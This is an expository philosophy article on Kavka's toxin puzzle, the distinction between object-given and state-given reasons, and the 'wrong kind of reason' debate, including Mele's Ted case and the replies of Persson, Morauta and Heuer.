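# The toxin puzzle and the wrong kind of reason to intend

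## The toxin case and the two kinds of reason it separates

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action. A person can win a million dollars by intending to drink a toxin, and does not have to drink it to keep the money. Gregory Kavka set out the puzzle in *The Toxin Puzzle* (*Analysis*, 1983), and it has since become a stock example in a wider debate about reasons. In that debate, a "reason" is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, or of having an attitude such as a belief, a desire or an intention. Money often counts in favour of doing things, and the puzzle is about what happens when someone offers it for an attitude instead.

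### The offer and its rules

An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink it the following afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and you have no doubt that it works. If you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. You don't have to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

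Kavka considers what you would try in this position. Planning to take the money and leave the vial alone fails, because if you plan this at midnight, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. Resolving to drink is also difficult, even though you would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars. By the afternoon, the money is either in your account or not, so drinking can only make you ill for a day, and you already know this tonight.

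The next idea, to intend now and change your mind later, fails even though the contract permits changes of mind, because you can't intend to drink while planning to abandon that intention. Someone who plans to form the intention, collect the money and then drop the intention is planning not to drink. At most, Kavka writes, such a person intends to intend to drink. People do drop sincere intentions, often because they learn something new, but you already know everything that bears on whether to drink. All you will learn in the morning is whether the billionaire has paid, and drinking is equally pointless either way.

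Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests giving yourself a new reason to drink. You could promise someone who will never release you from the promise. You could sign a contract that gives all your assets, including the million, to the political party you like least if you fail to drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you fail. Any of these would give you an excellent reason to drink, so you would intend to drink, and you would get the million and fall ill. But the billionaire's contract forbids such outside incentives. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and forgetting the main facts of the situation, which are ways of getting the intention without reasoning your way to it. With these options ruled out, you have to form the intention by thinking clearly about the offer.

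Two more attempts are both rather desperate. One borrows from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a choice is evidence of a reward but does not cause it. You look for signs that earlier takers of the offer won when, and only when, they drank. But you learn that you are the first to receive the offer or, in another version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. The other attempt is to grit your teeth as midnight approaches and mutter that you will drink the toxin.

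Kavka leaves the end of the story open and concludes, a little cautiously, that you cannot form the intention or have extreme difficulty forming it. Even extreme difficulty is odd, because you can easily drink from a vial, people form intentions to do such simple things many times a day, and you have an overwhelming incentive. Fear of the toxin is not the obstacle, since you would accept a day of illness if that earned you the million.

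### Kavka's two conclusions

In his first conclusion, Kavka proposes that intentions are "dispositions to act which are based on reasons to act", where the reasons are features of the act, or of its possible consequences, that the person values. Drinking the toxin has no such features. Kavka therefore concludes that you cannot intend to do something without a reason to do it, "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". If intentions were inner performances, commands to oneself, or decisions fully under a person's control, you could simply form the intention at midnight.

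The hedge at the end limits Kavka's claim to acts that a person sees no reason to perform and has a serious reason to avoid, like swallowing something that will make them sick. Without it, he would be committed to saying that nobody can intend an act for which they see no reason, however harmless the act. The hedged claim does not rule out intending to drink a vial of water when you are not thirsty. This difference matters for the criticism that Alfred Mele (1992) later made of this diagnosis in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*.

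Kavka's second conclusion is that reasons to intend can diverge from reasons to act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. Kavka thinks such cases confuse people because they judge an intention both by the consequences of having it and by whether the intended act is rational. These standards usually agree. When they conflict, he says, the person must give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of their rationality. Someone who managed to form the intention and carried it out would drink for no reason. Someone who failed to form it would lack an intention worth having for its results. Someone who formed it through self-deception would give up the correct belief that the money does not depend on drinking.

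Kavka had already encountered this divergence in a 1978 article on deterrence. A country may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, even though retaliating after deterrence has failed could do harm and no good. That intention is conditional, and if it works, the condition is never met. The intention in the toxin case is unconditional, so the person forming it at midnight cannot hope that the time to drink will never come.

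Kavka ends by arguing that people's reasons for action constrain what they can intend, just as their evidence constrains what they can believe. If the billionaire offered a million dollars for believing that the number of stars is even, you would badly want to believe it but have nothing to base the belief on. The parallel is good but looser than it first appears, because you can't change the number of stars, whereas whether you drink the toxin is entirely up to you. That may be why so many people first think the offer must be easy money.

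### Object-given and state-given reasons

Derek Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) introduced the usual names for these two kinds of reason, applying them to desires. Object-given reasons to want something are facts about the thing wanted, while state-given reasons are facts about having the desire. The distinction also applies to other attitudes, including intentions. An object-given reason for an intention is a fact about the intended act, and a state-given reason is a fact about having the intention, such as the fact that having it will be rewarded. Other authors call state-given reasons "attitude-given" or "attitude-related".

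Most of the examples in the table come from Pamela Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005). In the one about the butler, a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler is guilty, and you are a terrible liar.

| Attitude | Object-given reason | State-given reason |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the butler did it | The butler wanted revenge | Believing it is the only way to save your life |
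| Wanting to win tonight's game | You must win to reach the championships | Your teammates would take offence if you did not want to win |
| Intending to retaliate if attacked | Retaliating would prevent a second attack | Having the intention deters the first attack |
| Intending to drink the toxin | None, and a day's illness counts against | The million dollars |

For Parfit, both object-given and state-given reasons can concern either what is good in itself or what has good effects. If you are suffering, he writes, we may have two object-given reasons to want your suffering to end: its ending would be good in itself, and you could then enjoy life again. We may also have two state-given reasons for the same desire, because our having it may be good in itself and our sympathy may comfort you.

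The million dollars is a state-given reason only because the billionaire attached it to the intention to drink. Had the billionaire offered it for drinking, it would have been a consequence of the act and so an ordinary object-given reason to intend to drink, and you would have formed the intention without trouble. In *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, a survey of the debate, Jan Gertken and Benjamin Kiesewetter contrast the money with the fun of going to the movies. The fun is a reason to intend to go because it is a feature of going, whereas the money is not a feature of drinking.

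### Where the "wrong kind of reason" comes from

The phrase "wrong kind of reason" comes from the theory of value and at first had nothing to do with intentions. It belongs to the debate over the fitting-attitude analysis, on which to be valuable is to be something there are reasons to favour, or something it is fitting to favour. An admirable person is one whom there is reason to admire, and a desirable outcome is one there is reason to desire. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, trace the idea back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889, through A. C. Ewing in the 1940s, to its revival by T. M. Scanlon in 1998. The analysis is attractive mainly because it removes some of the mystery from value. If being valuable just is being something that people have reason to favour, there is no further puzzle about why anyone should care about valuable things.

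The analysis has difficulty with reasons to favour or not to favour a thing that are unrelated to what the thing is like. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave an example in 2000. You have a rich, generous and touchy friend, who will become less generous if he suspects you of envying his possessions. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it has no bearing on whether his possessions are enviable, which they may well be. D'Arms and Jacobson said that such strategic considerations seem to be the wrong kind of criticism of an emotion, and they called the difficulty the "conflation problem".

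Roger Crisp produced the opposite case in a book review the same year. An evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You now seem to have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, even though it does not deserve to be preferred. In the touchy friend case, the reason was against an attitude that its object did deserve. The demon case is a more direct problem for the analysis, which on a plain reading implies that the threat has made the mud valuable. The problem also extends beyond preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* points out that the demon could equally well demand that you admire someone who is not admirable or love someone who is not lovable.

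Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen preferred to call this the "Wrong Kind of Reasons" problem, and their name stuck. They chose it to make clear that such reasons may be quite satisfactory as reasons. The demon's threat is "wrong" only for the purpose of analyzing value. A defender of the analysis therefore has to separate the reasons that bear on value from those that don't without mentioning value, because otherwise the analysis would be circular.

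The label has since spread from value to belief and intention. Mark Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, begins with belief in God. Anselm offered what he took to be evidence that God exists, while Pascal offered the expected rewards of believing. Pascal's consideration is a standard example of a wrong kind of reason for belief, and Schroeder's example for intention is the toxin puzzle. The meaning of "wrong" is less obvious here, because nobody who discusses the toxin case is trying to explain the value of drinking toxin. Gertken and Kiesewetter note that some philosophers may use the phrase for any reason that resembles the demon's threat. In its broad use, a wrong kind of reason is a consideration that counts in favour of having an attitude without bearing on whether the attitude suits its object.

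### The mud and the toxin

The two cases are closely alike. In each, someone has attached a benefit to an attitude, and the benefit doesn't count in favour of what the attitude is about. It doesn't matter that the demon threatens while the billionaire pays. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that offering a reward would work as well as the threat, and the billionaire could just as easily be a blackmailer.

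But an intention is supposed to lead to an act, whereas once you prefer the saucer of mud, the demon requires nothing more. In the toxin case, the reward attaches to what Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call "the state that leads to the action", and the action is harmful. Someone who forms the intention at midnight knows they are on course to drink something nasty the next day and gain nothing by drinking it. The mud case lacks this complication, so lessons from the toxin case may not apply to attitudes in general. If the intention is hard to form because of the kind of reason on offer, preferring the mud should be hard in the same way. But the difficulty might instead come from the tie between intending and acting, and then the mud case would not help explain it.

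The toxin case raises three questions, and answering one does not automatically answer the others. The first is what blocks the intention. Kavka blamed the lack of a reason to drink, but the obstacle may instead be that you do not expect to drink. The second is whether the prize is a reason to intend at all. Parfit thinks that state-given reasons are better understood as reasons to want to have the attitude and to try to have it, rather than as reasons to have it. The third is what makes such a reason the wrong kind. Philosophers have proposed several tests, and the most familiar divides reasons into object-given and state-given ones. Schroeder points out that this third question remains even if Parfit is right, because someone who denies that the million dollars is a reason to intend must still say which considerations are.

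## What stops the intention from forming: Mele on reasons and belief

Kavka thought that you fail to form the intention because you have no reason to drink. Mele thinks you fail because you are convinced that you won't drink or even try to. An ordinary person both lacks a reason and has this conviction, so the ordinary case can't show which one blocks the intention. Mele therefore looks for someone who knows they have no reason to drink but expects to drink anyway. If such a person could form the intention and win the million, the lack of a reason could not by itself be what stops the rest of us.

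### Who is allowed to win

Mele adds a rule, which he calls condition C, to the billionaire's contract. At midnight, the winner must intend to drink and must also be convinced that she will have no reason to drink the next day. Without this rule, someone could win by finding a reason to drink, and we would learn nothing from her success about whether intentions need such reasons.

The rule disqualifies people who always carry out their intentions. A strong-willed person of this kind might intend to drink, trusting her commitment to make her follow through. But once she has formed the intention, that commitment gives her a reason to drink. If she is counting on it at midnight, she is not convinced that she will have no reason to drink, unless she is deceiving herself or is confused about what reasons are.

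Condition C also disqualifies anyone who accepts David Gauthier's bolder reply to the puzzle, because, whether or not he is right, she will believe at midnight that she has a reason to drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argues that drinking is rational because the best course of action you can choose is to intend to drink and then drink. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be even better, but, as Kavka saw, nobody can plan that. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises this reply and a related one by Edward McClennen. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objects that forming an intention may be rational even though carrying it out would be irrational.

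Mele thinks it would be hopeless to try instead to make yourself so irrational by tomorrow that you will drink for no reason. Irrational people still have reasons for what they do intentionally, and being irrational doesn't make anyone more likely to drink toxins by accident.

### Drinking by accident

You could still form the intention by planning to drink the toxin accidentally. Suppose that tonight you can arrange for the toxin to end up in tomorrow's afternoon tea, and for yourself to have forgotten about it by then. At midnight, you can intend to drink the toxin unknowingly with your tea tomorrow. You know at midnight that you will have a reason to drink the tea but none to drink the toxin, so you meet condition C. You won't get the money, though, because the billionaire forbids forgetting.

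Mele still draws a lesson from the case, because the ban on forgetting comes from the billionaire's contract, not from the nature of intentions. If the contract is the only obstacle, then you can have an intention that is not based on a reason to do what you intend, and Kavka's general account of intentions is wrong. You may think this is closer to a plan to trick yourself than an intention to drink toxin, but Mele doesn't rest his whole argument on it. He admits that Kavka could retreat to a weaker claim, that intentions to do something *intentionally* always rest on reasons to do it. To refute that claim, Mele needs an example of someone who will drink the toxin intentionally.

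### Ted

Mele describes a man named Ted who ended up drinking any liquid toxin that was nearby, at first because he mistook it for water or iced tea and later, when he had become more careful, in his sleep. Ted eventually discovers that an evil genius is determined to make him drink any nearby toxin that won't kill him. The genius will leave Ted alone only if he knows that Ted is going to drink the toxin intentionally, and he won't let Ted get rid of it any other way. The billionaire, who knows nothing about this, offers Ted the usual deal. Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and be paid for it.

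Ted has no more reason to drink than you do, but he is sure that he will drink, and you are sure that you won't. Mele connects this difference to a belief constraint on intention, which many philosophers accept in some form. In the version he uses as an illustration, you cannot intend to do something while believing that you won't, or probably won't, do it, which rules out your intending to drink but not Ted's.

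But Ted remembers from his philosophy classes Donald Davidson and Alvin Goldman's thesis that people do something intentionally only if they do it for a reason. He will have no reason to drink, so it seems that he will drink unintentionally, as usual. If he believes that his intention can make no difference even to whether he drinks intentionally, it is hard to see how he could form it rather than only predict that he will drink.

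Mele solves this problem by stipulating that Ted never loses an intention unless he carries it out or deliberately abandons it, and that he would abandon one only if he had a reason to. If you somehow formed the intention to drink, you would have an excellent reason to abandon it once the money arrived, because you would avoid a day's illness. Ted would gain nothing by abandoning it, because the genius would make him drink anyway. So if he forms the intention tonight, he can expect it to last until it is time to drink and then work like his other intentions. He decides to drink the toxin at 12:01 p.m. in his kitchen, stirred into a milk shake to make the taste more bearable, and goes to bed confident that he will have the money in the morning.

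One might object that nobody can intend to do what they believe they will do regardless. Mele answers that it is still up to Ted whether he drinks intentionally or unintentionally. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, gives a more realistic example. Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, notices during a boring philosophy talk that she will start cursing unintentionally within a minute. She decides to start right away, perhaps to gain a sense of control or to make the talk stop. Laura intends to do what she would have done anyway, so this part of Ted's story seems possible. But her case doesn't support the rest of his story, because she has reasons to curse and Ted has no reason to drink.

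### Picking for a million dollars

If the million dollars is not a reason to drink, how can it produce Ted's intention? Mele compares Ted's situation to that of Buridan's ass, a hypothetical donkey that stands between two equally good piles of hay and has no reason to prefer either. People in this position do pick one, sometimes by tossing a coin. To pick an option in this sense is to form an intention to take it. The coin toss can settle which pile a person intends to take without making either pile better.

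Ted must drink either intentionally or unintentionally. He doesn't care which, and neither will get him anything he wants. Mele argues that if a coin toss can settle what someone intends in such a case, a million dollars can too. The money is a state-given reason, but here it settles what Ted intends, as a reason for acting normally does. The comparison is not exact, because someone who tosses a coin usually has good reasons for both options, and Ted has none for either. But Ted will drink either way, so he doesn't need a reason to prefer drinking to not drinking.

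You are not in this position, because your alternative to drinking intentionally is to leave the vial alone. That is clearly better, so there is no tie for the million to break.

If Ted drinks because he intends to, he drinks intentionally, even though he has no reason to drink. This contradicts Davidson, who wrote that it is "(logically) impossible to perform an intentional action without some appropriate reason". Mele narrows the thesis to intentional acts that people also intend, which leaves out side effects and the small routine movements that make up a larger action. Ted's drinking is a counterexample even to the narrower thesis. A defender could insist that the thesis is a conceptual truth and that Ted therefore doesn't really intend to drink, but this would assume what Mele is disputing.

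Mele also thinks the intention itself could not be Ted's reason for drinking. If you ask Mele why he turned on his computer and he replies that he intended to, you learn that he didn't do it by accident, but not that his reason was to show his daughter how it worked. Mele allows that intending something for its own sake, such as doing what is right, may be a reason to do it, but Ted doesn't want to drink the toxin for its own sake.

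Mele thinks this does only limited damage to Davidson's view, because the exceptions he finds all involve people who believe they will do something whatever they intend. Kavka pointed out to him that such people may be less far-fetched in nuclear deterrence. Suppose a president believes that his country would retaliate after a nuclear attack whatever he did, because the surviving generals would ignore an order not to. He could rationally form the intention to retaliate, and announce it, purely to deter an attack.

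### Is Ted rational?

Mele argues that Ted's intention is rational at midnight. Ted has an excellent reason to have it and little or no reason not to, since he will be ill either way. By the time he drinks, the money is in his account and he no longer has a reason to intend to drink. But he has no reason to drop the intention either, because dropping it would not save him from the toxin. Mele says that Ted is stuck with the intention, and that it is neither positively rational nor positively irrational. He notes that Ted would be justified in keeping it under Gilbert Harman's principle that people are justified in keeping an intention unless they have a special reason to give it up.

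The drinking itself is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether Ted has a reason not to drink. Mele compares Ted with Sam, who can win a million dollars only by swimming the English Channel, starting immediately. Sam knows he can't swim. On what Mele calls an "ability-sensitive" conception of having a reason, Sam has no reason to swim the Channel, because he has no reason even to try. Ted knows he can't avoid drinking, so on the same conception he has no reason not to drink, and drinking isn't irrational. On a different conception, people can have reasons to do things they know they can't do. Ted then has a reason not to drink, because the toxin will make him ill, and no reason to drink. Mele doesn't object to calling drinking irrational in this sense, though he thinks trying to resist would be pointless.

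### What is left of Kavka's claim

How much of Kavka's diagnosis is right also depends on who is right about Sam. If Ted's story is coherent, Kavka's general account of intentions is false. But his more careful claim applies only to people who have no reason to act and substantial reasons *not* to.

On the ability-sensitive conception, Ted has no reason not to drink, so the careful claim doesn't apply to him and he can't be a counterexample to it. On the other conception, he is a counterexample, because he has a substantial reason not to drink and intends to drink anyway. Mele doesn't commit himself to either conception. He introduces Ted as having "the usual excellent reason not to drink", but when defending Ted's rationality, he argues that Ted has no such reason if reasons depend on ability.

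The ability-sensitive reading seems to suit Kavka's purpose better. You can avoid the illness by leaving the vial alone, so the prospect of illness gives you a reason to decide against drinking. Ted will be ill whatever he decides. Mele wanted to compare people who equally lack a reason to drink but differ in whether they expect to. On this reading, though, you have something to lose by drinking and Ted doesn't, and that difference could also explain why he can win the money and you can't.

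The forgetting case avoids this difficulty. When you make your plan, you could still keep the toxin out of your tea, so the illness is a reason against drinking even on the ability-sensitive conception. The case is therefore a counterexample to Kavka's careful claim as he worded it. But Kavka could restrict the claim to things that people intend to do intentionally, which would leave Ted as the only counterexample.

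For ordinary people, the two diagnoses are therefore closer than they first appear. Mele agrees that you expect not to drink because you have no reason to drink and good reasons not to. But he thinks the lack of a reason stops the intention only indirectly, by leading you to believe that you won't even try to drink.

### Belief or motive?

Philosophers disagree about how strong the belief constraint is. In three experiments reported in *Impossible Intentions* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri 2021), participants firmly accepted that people can intend outcomes they believe to be impossible. If ordinary usage is a good guide, this counts against the constraint Mele uses as an illustration. But people can try to do what they think is impossible, so the finding does not count against the weaker constraint he relies on in the end, that you cannot intend to do something if you are convinced that you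 won't even *try* to do it.

Buckwalter and Turri (2024), in *Toxic intentions*, ran three experiments based on the toxin puzzle. They conclude that the ordinary concept of intention doesn't require a practical reason for the intended act, and that people regard intentions as just as voluntary as decisions. This is evidence against Kavka's diagnosis as an account of the ordinary concept. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone could win the million, because people may say that someone intends to drink the toxin even if they couldn't form that intention themselves.

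Rudy-Hiller agrees with Mele that Ted can win, but thinks that Mele's explanation is incomplete. He distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, which explain it by showing what moved the person to act. Someone can look for the motivating reasons behind a terrible crime without thinking that anything justified it. According to Rudy-Hiller, you cannot intend to do something later if you believe that you will then have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. You don't need to have an explanation in mind, as long as you don't believe that there is none.

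He ties intentions to motives because people often intend to do things that they don't think are justified. Weak-willed people do this, as do people who knowingly pursue something bad. Their acts still make sense given their motives. But once the money is settled, you can find no motive that would lead you to drink the toxin, and Rudy-Hiller thinks this is why you are convinced that you won't try.

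On this account, Ted does have a motive to drink, which is that he has formed the intention to and has no reason to revoke it. He could give that answer if he asked himself why he was drinking. Rudy-Hiller compares this to sheer wilfulness, when people do something just because they have decided to. Ted knows at midnight that he will have this motive, so he isn't convinced that he won't try to drink.

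This conflicts with Mele's point about the computer, since he denies that Ted's intention is a reason for drinking. Rudy-Hiller replies that the intention is only a motivating reason, and that condition C concerns normative reasons. But Mele says that by "reasons" he means psychological states, such as a desire and a belief together, and these sound more like motivating reasons. If condition C covers motivating reasons too, Ted would violate it on Rudy-Hiller's account.

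Another question is why you couldn't use Ted's answer yourself. If you formed the intention, you too could say in the afternoon that you were drinking because you had decided to. But unlike Ted, you would have a reason to revoke the decision, because revoking it would spare you the illness. So Rudy-Hiller's explanation also depends on your being able to avoid the ill effects of drinking, which Ted can't do.

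In *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, Semerani (2025) asks why state-given reasons can't get us to intend things we have reasons against doing, such as drinking the toxin. We can intend to do things we have some reasons not to do, like going to the dentist. We can also form an intention for a state-given reason when we have no particular reason to do the thing itself. For example, you might choose between two equally good hotels tonight just so that you can stop thinking about it. Semerani thinks nobody has properly addressed why state-given reasons don't also work when we have reasons against the action.

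Mele's account suggests part of an answer. If the billionaire offered you the million for intending to drink a glass of water, you could decide to drink it and expect to follow through, because you would have no reason to change your mind in the morning. With the toxin, you know that you would change your mind as soon as you had the money, so deciding to drink it would not make you expect to drink it. Semerani also rejects an explanation from belief, but a stronger one, on which intending to do something is, or involves, believing that you will do it. Mele holds only that you can't intend to do something if you are convinced you won't even try.

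## Whether the prize is a reason to intend at all

A million dollars seems like an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, even if something stops you from forming the intention. Kavka and Mele both treat the prize as such a reason. Some other philosophers think it is only a reason to *want* the intention and to try to form it, and that you have no reason to have it.

### A useful desire for torture

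Parfit takes this view of desires, reclassifying state-given reasons to have a desire as object-given reasons to want to have it. Suppose you know that someone will torture you tomorrow. You would have a better evening if you wanted this to happen, because you could look forward to it. It might then be rational to make yourself want the torture, if you could. But Parfit thinks the desire would still be irrational, because it is irrational to want torture for its own sake. He calls this "rational irrationality", a term he introduced in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) for cases in which it is rational to make oneself irrational.

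On his account, a desire is rational if it depends on beliefs that would, if true, give you reasons for it. He rejects the idea that a desire is rational if having it does some good. You correctly believe that wanting the torture would cheer you up, but that belief is about the desire. This makes it rational only to want the desire and to try to acquire it.

Parfit is writing about desires here, so applying his view to the toxin case is an inference. On that view, the million dollars would be a reason to want to intend to drink the toxin, and to try to form that intention. If the billionaire allowed hypnotists, hiring one could be rational. The resulting intention would still be irrational, because nothing about drinking the toxin supports it.

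Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find no argument for this view beyond an appeal to intuitions that they don't share. It seems to them that the person facing torture does have a reason to want it.

### The angry courtier

Allan Gibbard had made a similar point about emotions in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). In his example, Cleopatra has unjustly ordered an execution, and anger would do her courtier no good. Gibbard says it is rational for the courtier to be angry and also rational for him to want not to be.

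Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen use the courtier to restate an objection by D'Arms and Jacobson. If the courtier felt everything he endorses feeling, he would be angry to his own disadvantage and would wish in vain that he weren't. D'Arms and Jacobson find this result "deeply unacceptable". If the disadvantage were also a reason against *being* angry, it could outweigh the injustice, and he would no longer endorse his anger.

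In *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, Persson defends the view that Parfit and Gibbard share. He doubts that the courtier would wish in vain not to be angry. If the courtier badly wanted this, he would try not to think about the injustice and would probably succeed. People often get rid of unwelcome emotions this way.

This is true to life, but the objection is about what the courtier endorses, and he calms down only by ignoring good reasons for his anger. Gibbard may have to accept that a courtier who kept all his reasons in mind would be angry and wish he weren't, which is perhaps true of many people who work for tyrants.

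### Useful acts and useful attitudes

If an act would be useful, that is a reason to do it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask why the same shouldn't hold for attitudes. They agree that you have reasons to want a useful attitude and to try to have it, but they think this is because you have reasons to have the attitude itself.

Persson accepts the comparison but thinks it supports the other side. He holds that when you are able to do something, a reason to do it is a reason to want, intend or try to do it. So the value of an act gives you a reason for an attitude towards the act, and the value of an attitude likewise gives you a reason for a further attitude towards that attitude, such as wanting to have it. Acts seem different because we can often perform them at will. If you want to flip a switch, you can just flip it, but if you want to desire a saucer of mud, you have to find something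 appealing about mud.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also point out that you escape the demon's punishment only by desiring the mud, not by wanting or trying to desire it. The billionaire likewise pays nothing for trying to intend. Persson agrees but denies that this makes the reward a reason for the desire. The warmth of the sea is a reason to want to swim in it, not a reason for the sea. So we should expect a fact about a desire or an intention to be a reason to want that desire or intention.

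The pattern doesn't settle whether the money is a reason to intend, because the money could be a reason both to want the intention and to have it. To rule this out, Persson needs a test for which attitude a reason supports.

### Where the irrationality lies

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen use the toxin case to argue that "rational irrationality" is a misleading label for useful desires. They grant that you have a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. They think the label fits this case because the intention brings the benefit and the drinking is irrational. In the torture case, the desire itself brings the benefit, so it corresponds to the intention, which they think you have a reason to have, and not to the drinking. The same is true of desiring the saucer of mud.

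This argument shows that Parfit's label covers two different kinds of case. It doesn't show that the prize is a reason to intend, because that is one of its assumptions. Someone who agrees with Parfit about torture would probably deny that assumption.

Persson objects that the irrationality can't lie only in the drinking. Once you intend to drink, you don't have to decide whether to act on your intention. If you did, you would also have to decide whether to act on that decision, and so on without end. Whether you drink depends on things like your muscles working and nobody stopping you. If sudden paralysis stopped you just as you were about to drink, you would avoid the illness but be no less irrational.

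He seems right about someone with the vial at their lips. But he assumes that the intention leads immediately to the act, whereas an intention formed at midnight has to last until the afternoon. You could reconsider in the morning, and you would have a good reason to. So we could judge the intention differently at midnight and at the time of drinking, as Mele did with Ted.

### Responding directly to a reason

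Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that even if Parfit and Gibbard were right, the problem about value would return in another form. A defender of the fitting-attitude analysis would have to explain what makes something a reason to *want* an attitude rather than a reason to *have* it, again without mentioning value.

Persson tries to answer this by distinguishing primary from secondary reasons. A reason for an attitude is primary if you can respond to it directly by forming the attitude, because you see it as justifying that attitude. This means you accept some reasoning that starts from the reason and ends in the attitude. If you thought nature showed clear signs of design, you could reason your way to believing in God. If you thought instead that God gives believers eternal bliss, your reasoning would end in a desire to believe, which might lead you to look for evidence. The promise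 of bliss is therefore a primary reason to want to believe, but only a secondary reason to believe.

Responding directly to a fact isn't enough to make that fact your reason. If you tell Persson that you just had an ice cream, he may immediately want one too, but your having had one is not his reason, because you have only reminded him how nice ice cream is.

He also argues from how hard it is to desire things on demand. If the demon's threat were a reason to desire the mud in the same sense that it is a reason to want that desire, a severe enough threat should easily produce both desires. But you would immediately want to desire the mud and then struggle to desire it.

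On this account, the million dollars is only a secondary reason to intend to drink the toxin. Persson thinks you can intend to do something later only if you expect the intention could last until then. An intention to drink the toxin couldn't, because you know you will have no reason to drink once the deadline has passed. You can still want to have the intention, and you might hire a hypnotist to convince you that the billionaire pays only people who drink. You could even intend *to make it the case* that you drink tomorrow, though you still couldn't intend to drink.

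Ted is a problem for Persson's account, because he can expect his intention to last and he forms it for the money. If Mele is right that this is possible, Ted seems to respond directly to the prize. Persson would then have to say either that the prize is a primary reason for Ted, though not for you, or that Ted doesn't really see the prize as justifying his intention.

### Could you intend for the sake of the prize?

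The idea that you must be able to respond to a reason leads to a short argument against counting the prize as a reason to intend:

1. A fact is a reason for you to intend to do something only if you could intend to do it on the basis of that fact.
2. You could not intend to drink the toxin on the basis of the prize.
3. So the prize is not a reason for you to intend to drink the toxin.

Premise 1 is the response condition, applied to intentions. Many philosophers, most famously Bernard Williams, accept a similar condition on reasons to act. Morauta (2010), in *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend*, examines a more general version of the argument. Its second premise is that you can never intend to do something on the basis of a fact that isn't a reason to do it. If this is true, nobody ever has a "state-based" reason to intend, which is Morauta's term for a reason to intend to do something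 that isn't also a reason to do it. He warns that this is not the same as a state-given reason, which is defined by what the fact is about rather than by its failure to support the action, although the prize is both kinds of reason.

Morauta has doubts about the response condition. Will loves surprise parties, and one is waiting for him next door. That seems to be a reason for him to go next door, but he can't go for that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise. Mary is an "obsessive killjoy" who can't do anything she believes would be fun. The fact that she would enjoy tonight's concert still seems to be a reason for her to go.

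These examples may do little to show that the prize is a reason to intend. Will can't know about his reason without destroying it, and Mary has a psychological problem. Someone could restrict the condition to people who know the relevant fact and have no such problem. The restricted condition would still apply to you, because you know all about the prize and your difficulty doesn't come from an odd upbringing.

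### Raising an arm and going to the movies

Morauta mainly criticizes the general second premise. One problem is that people make mistakes. Erica might intend to drink a beer because it is Tuesday, wrongly thinking this is a reason to drink it. A defender could limit the premise to people who *know* that a fact is no reason to act, so Morauta looks for examples of people who know this and still intend on the basis of the fact.

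In one example, a billionaire offers Morauta a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, he intends to raise his arm thirty seconds after that. She will pay before the time comes to raise it, and she doesn't care whether he does. Morauta is fairly sure he could form this intention for the money, perhaps with a little training, and quite sure somebody could.

The other example is more ordinary. Claire can't decide whether to see a movie tonight or have dinner at home with her friends. The options are about equally good, and her indecision is keeping her from her work. She could decide on the movie partly to put the matter out of her mind, knowing that this is no reason to go. Deciding early would also let her buy cheap tickets and tell her friends not to cook for her. Morauta thinks everyday benefits like these make a better case for state-based reasons than a billionaire's prize does.

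But a decision to stay at home would clear Claire's mind just as well. Heuer (2018), in *Reasons to Intend*, argues that considerations of this sort are reasons to make up your mind now, not reasons to form any particular intention. She is discussing a similar example of Schroeder's, about a theatre trip, but her point applies equally to Claire. It doesn't apply to the arm-raising case, where only one intention wins the money. Morauta has found that some people accept what he says about Claire but are less sure about the arm-raising case, though Claire is the weaker example if Heuer is right.

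Morauta calls the toxin case a bad place to start thinking about these reasons, because the person has no reason to drink and will probably expect not to. If you can't help believing that you won't drink, the belief constraint implies that you can't intend to drink for any reason. Together with the response condition, this means that the prize is not a reason for *you* to intend to drink. But Morauta doubts that everyone who received the offer would have this belief. Some people don't think ahead, and others are convinced that they always do what they intend.

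It would follow that an overconfident person could have a reason to intend when a clear-headed person does not, even though the million dollars is worth as much to both. This is odd, and it may be a better objection to the response condition than the surprise party.

Someone who intended to drink for the money might still be irrational. Morauta imagines Emily, who forms the intention to drink in order to win the prize, while believing that she ought not to drink. He agrees that she is irrational, but only because she intends to do what she believes she ought not to do. If she intended to raise her arm for a million dollars, she would not be irrational. For Morauta, then, the intention to drink can be irrational even if the prize is a reason to have it. Parfit's treatment of useful desires leaves out this possibility.

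### A reason you can't follow directly

Heuer thinks that a person can have a reason to intend something even when they can't form the intention for that reason. For example, Paul is very nervous about a date at the cinema tomorrow, and he would calm down now if he knew that his friend Ellie intended to come too. Ellie has no interest in the film and thinks that her being there would be awkward or pointless. According to Heuer, she has a reason to intend to go but no reason to go. She can't form the intention just to calm Paul down, but she could give herself a reason to go by promising him that she will be there.

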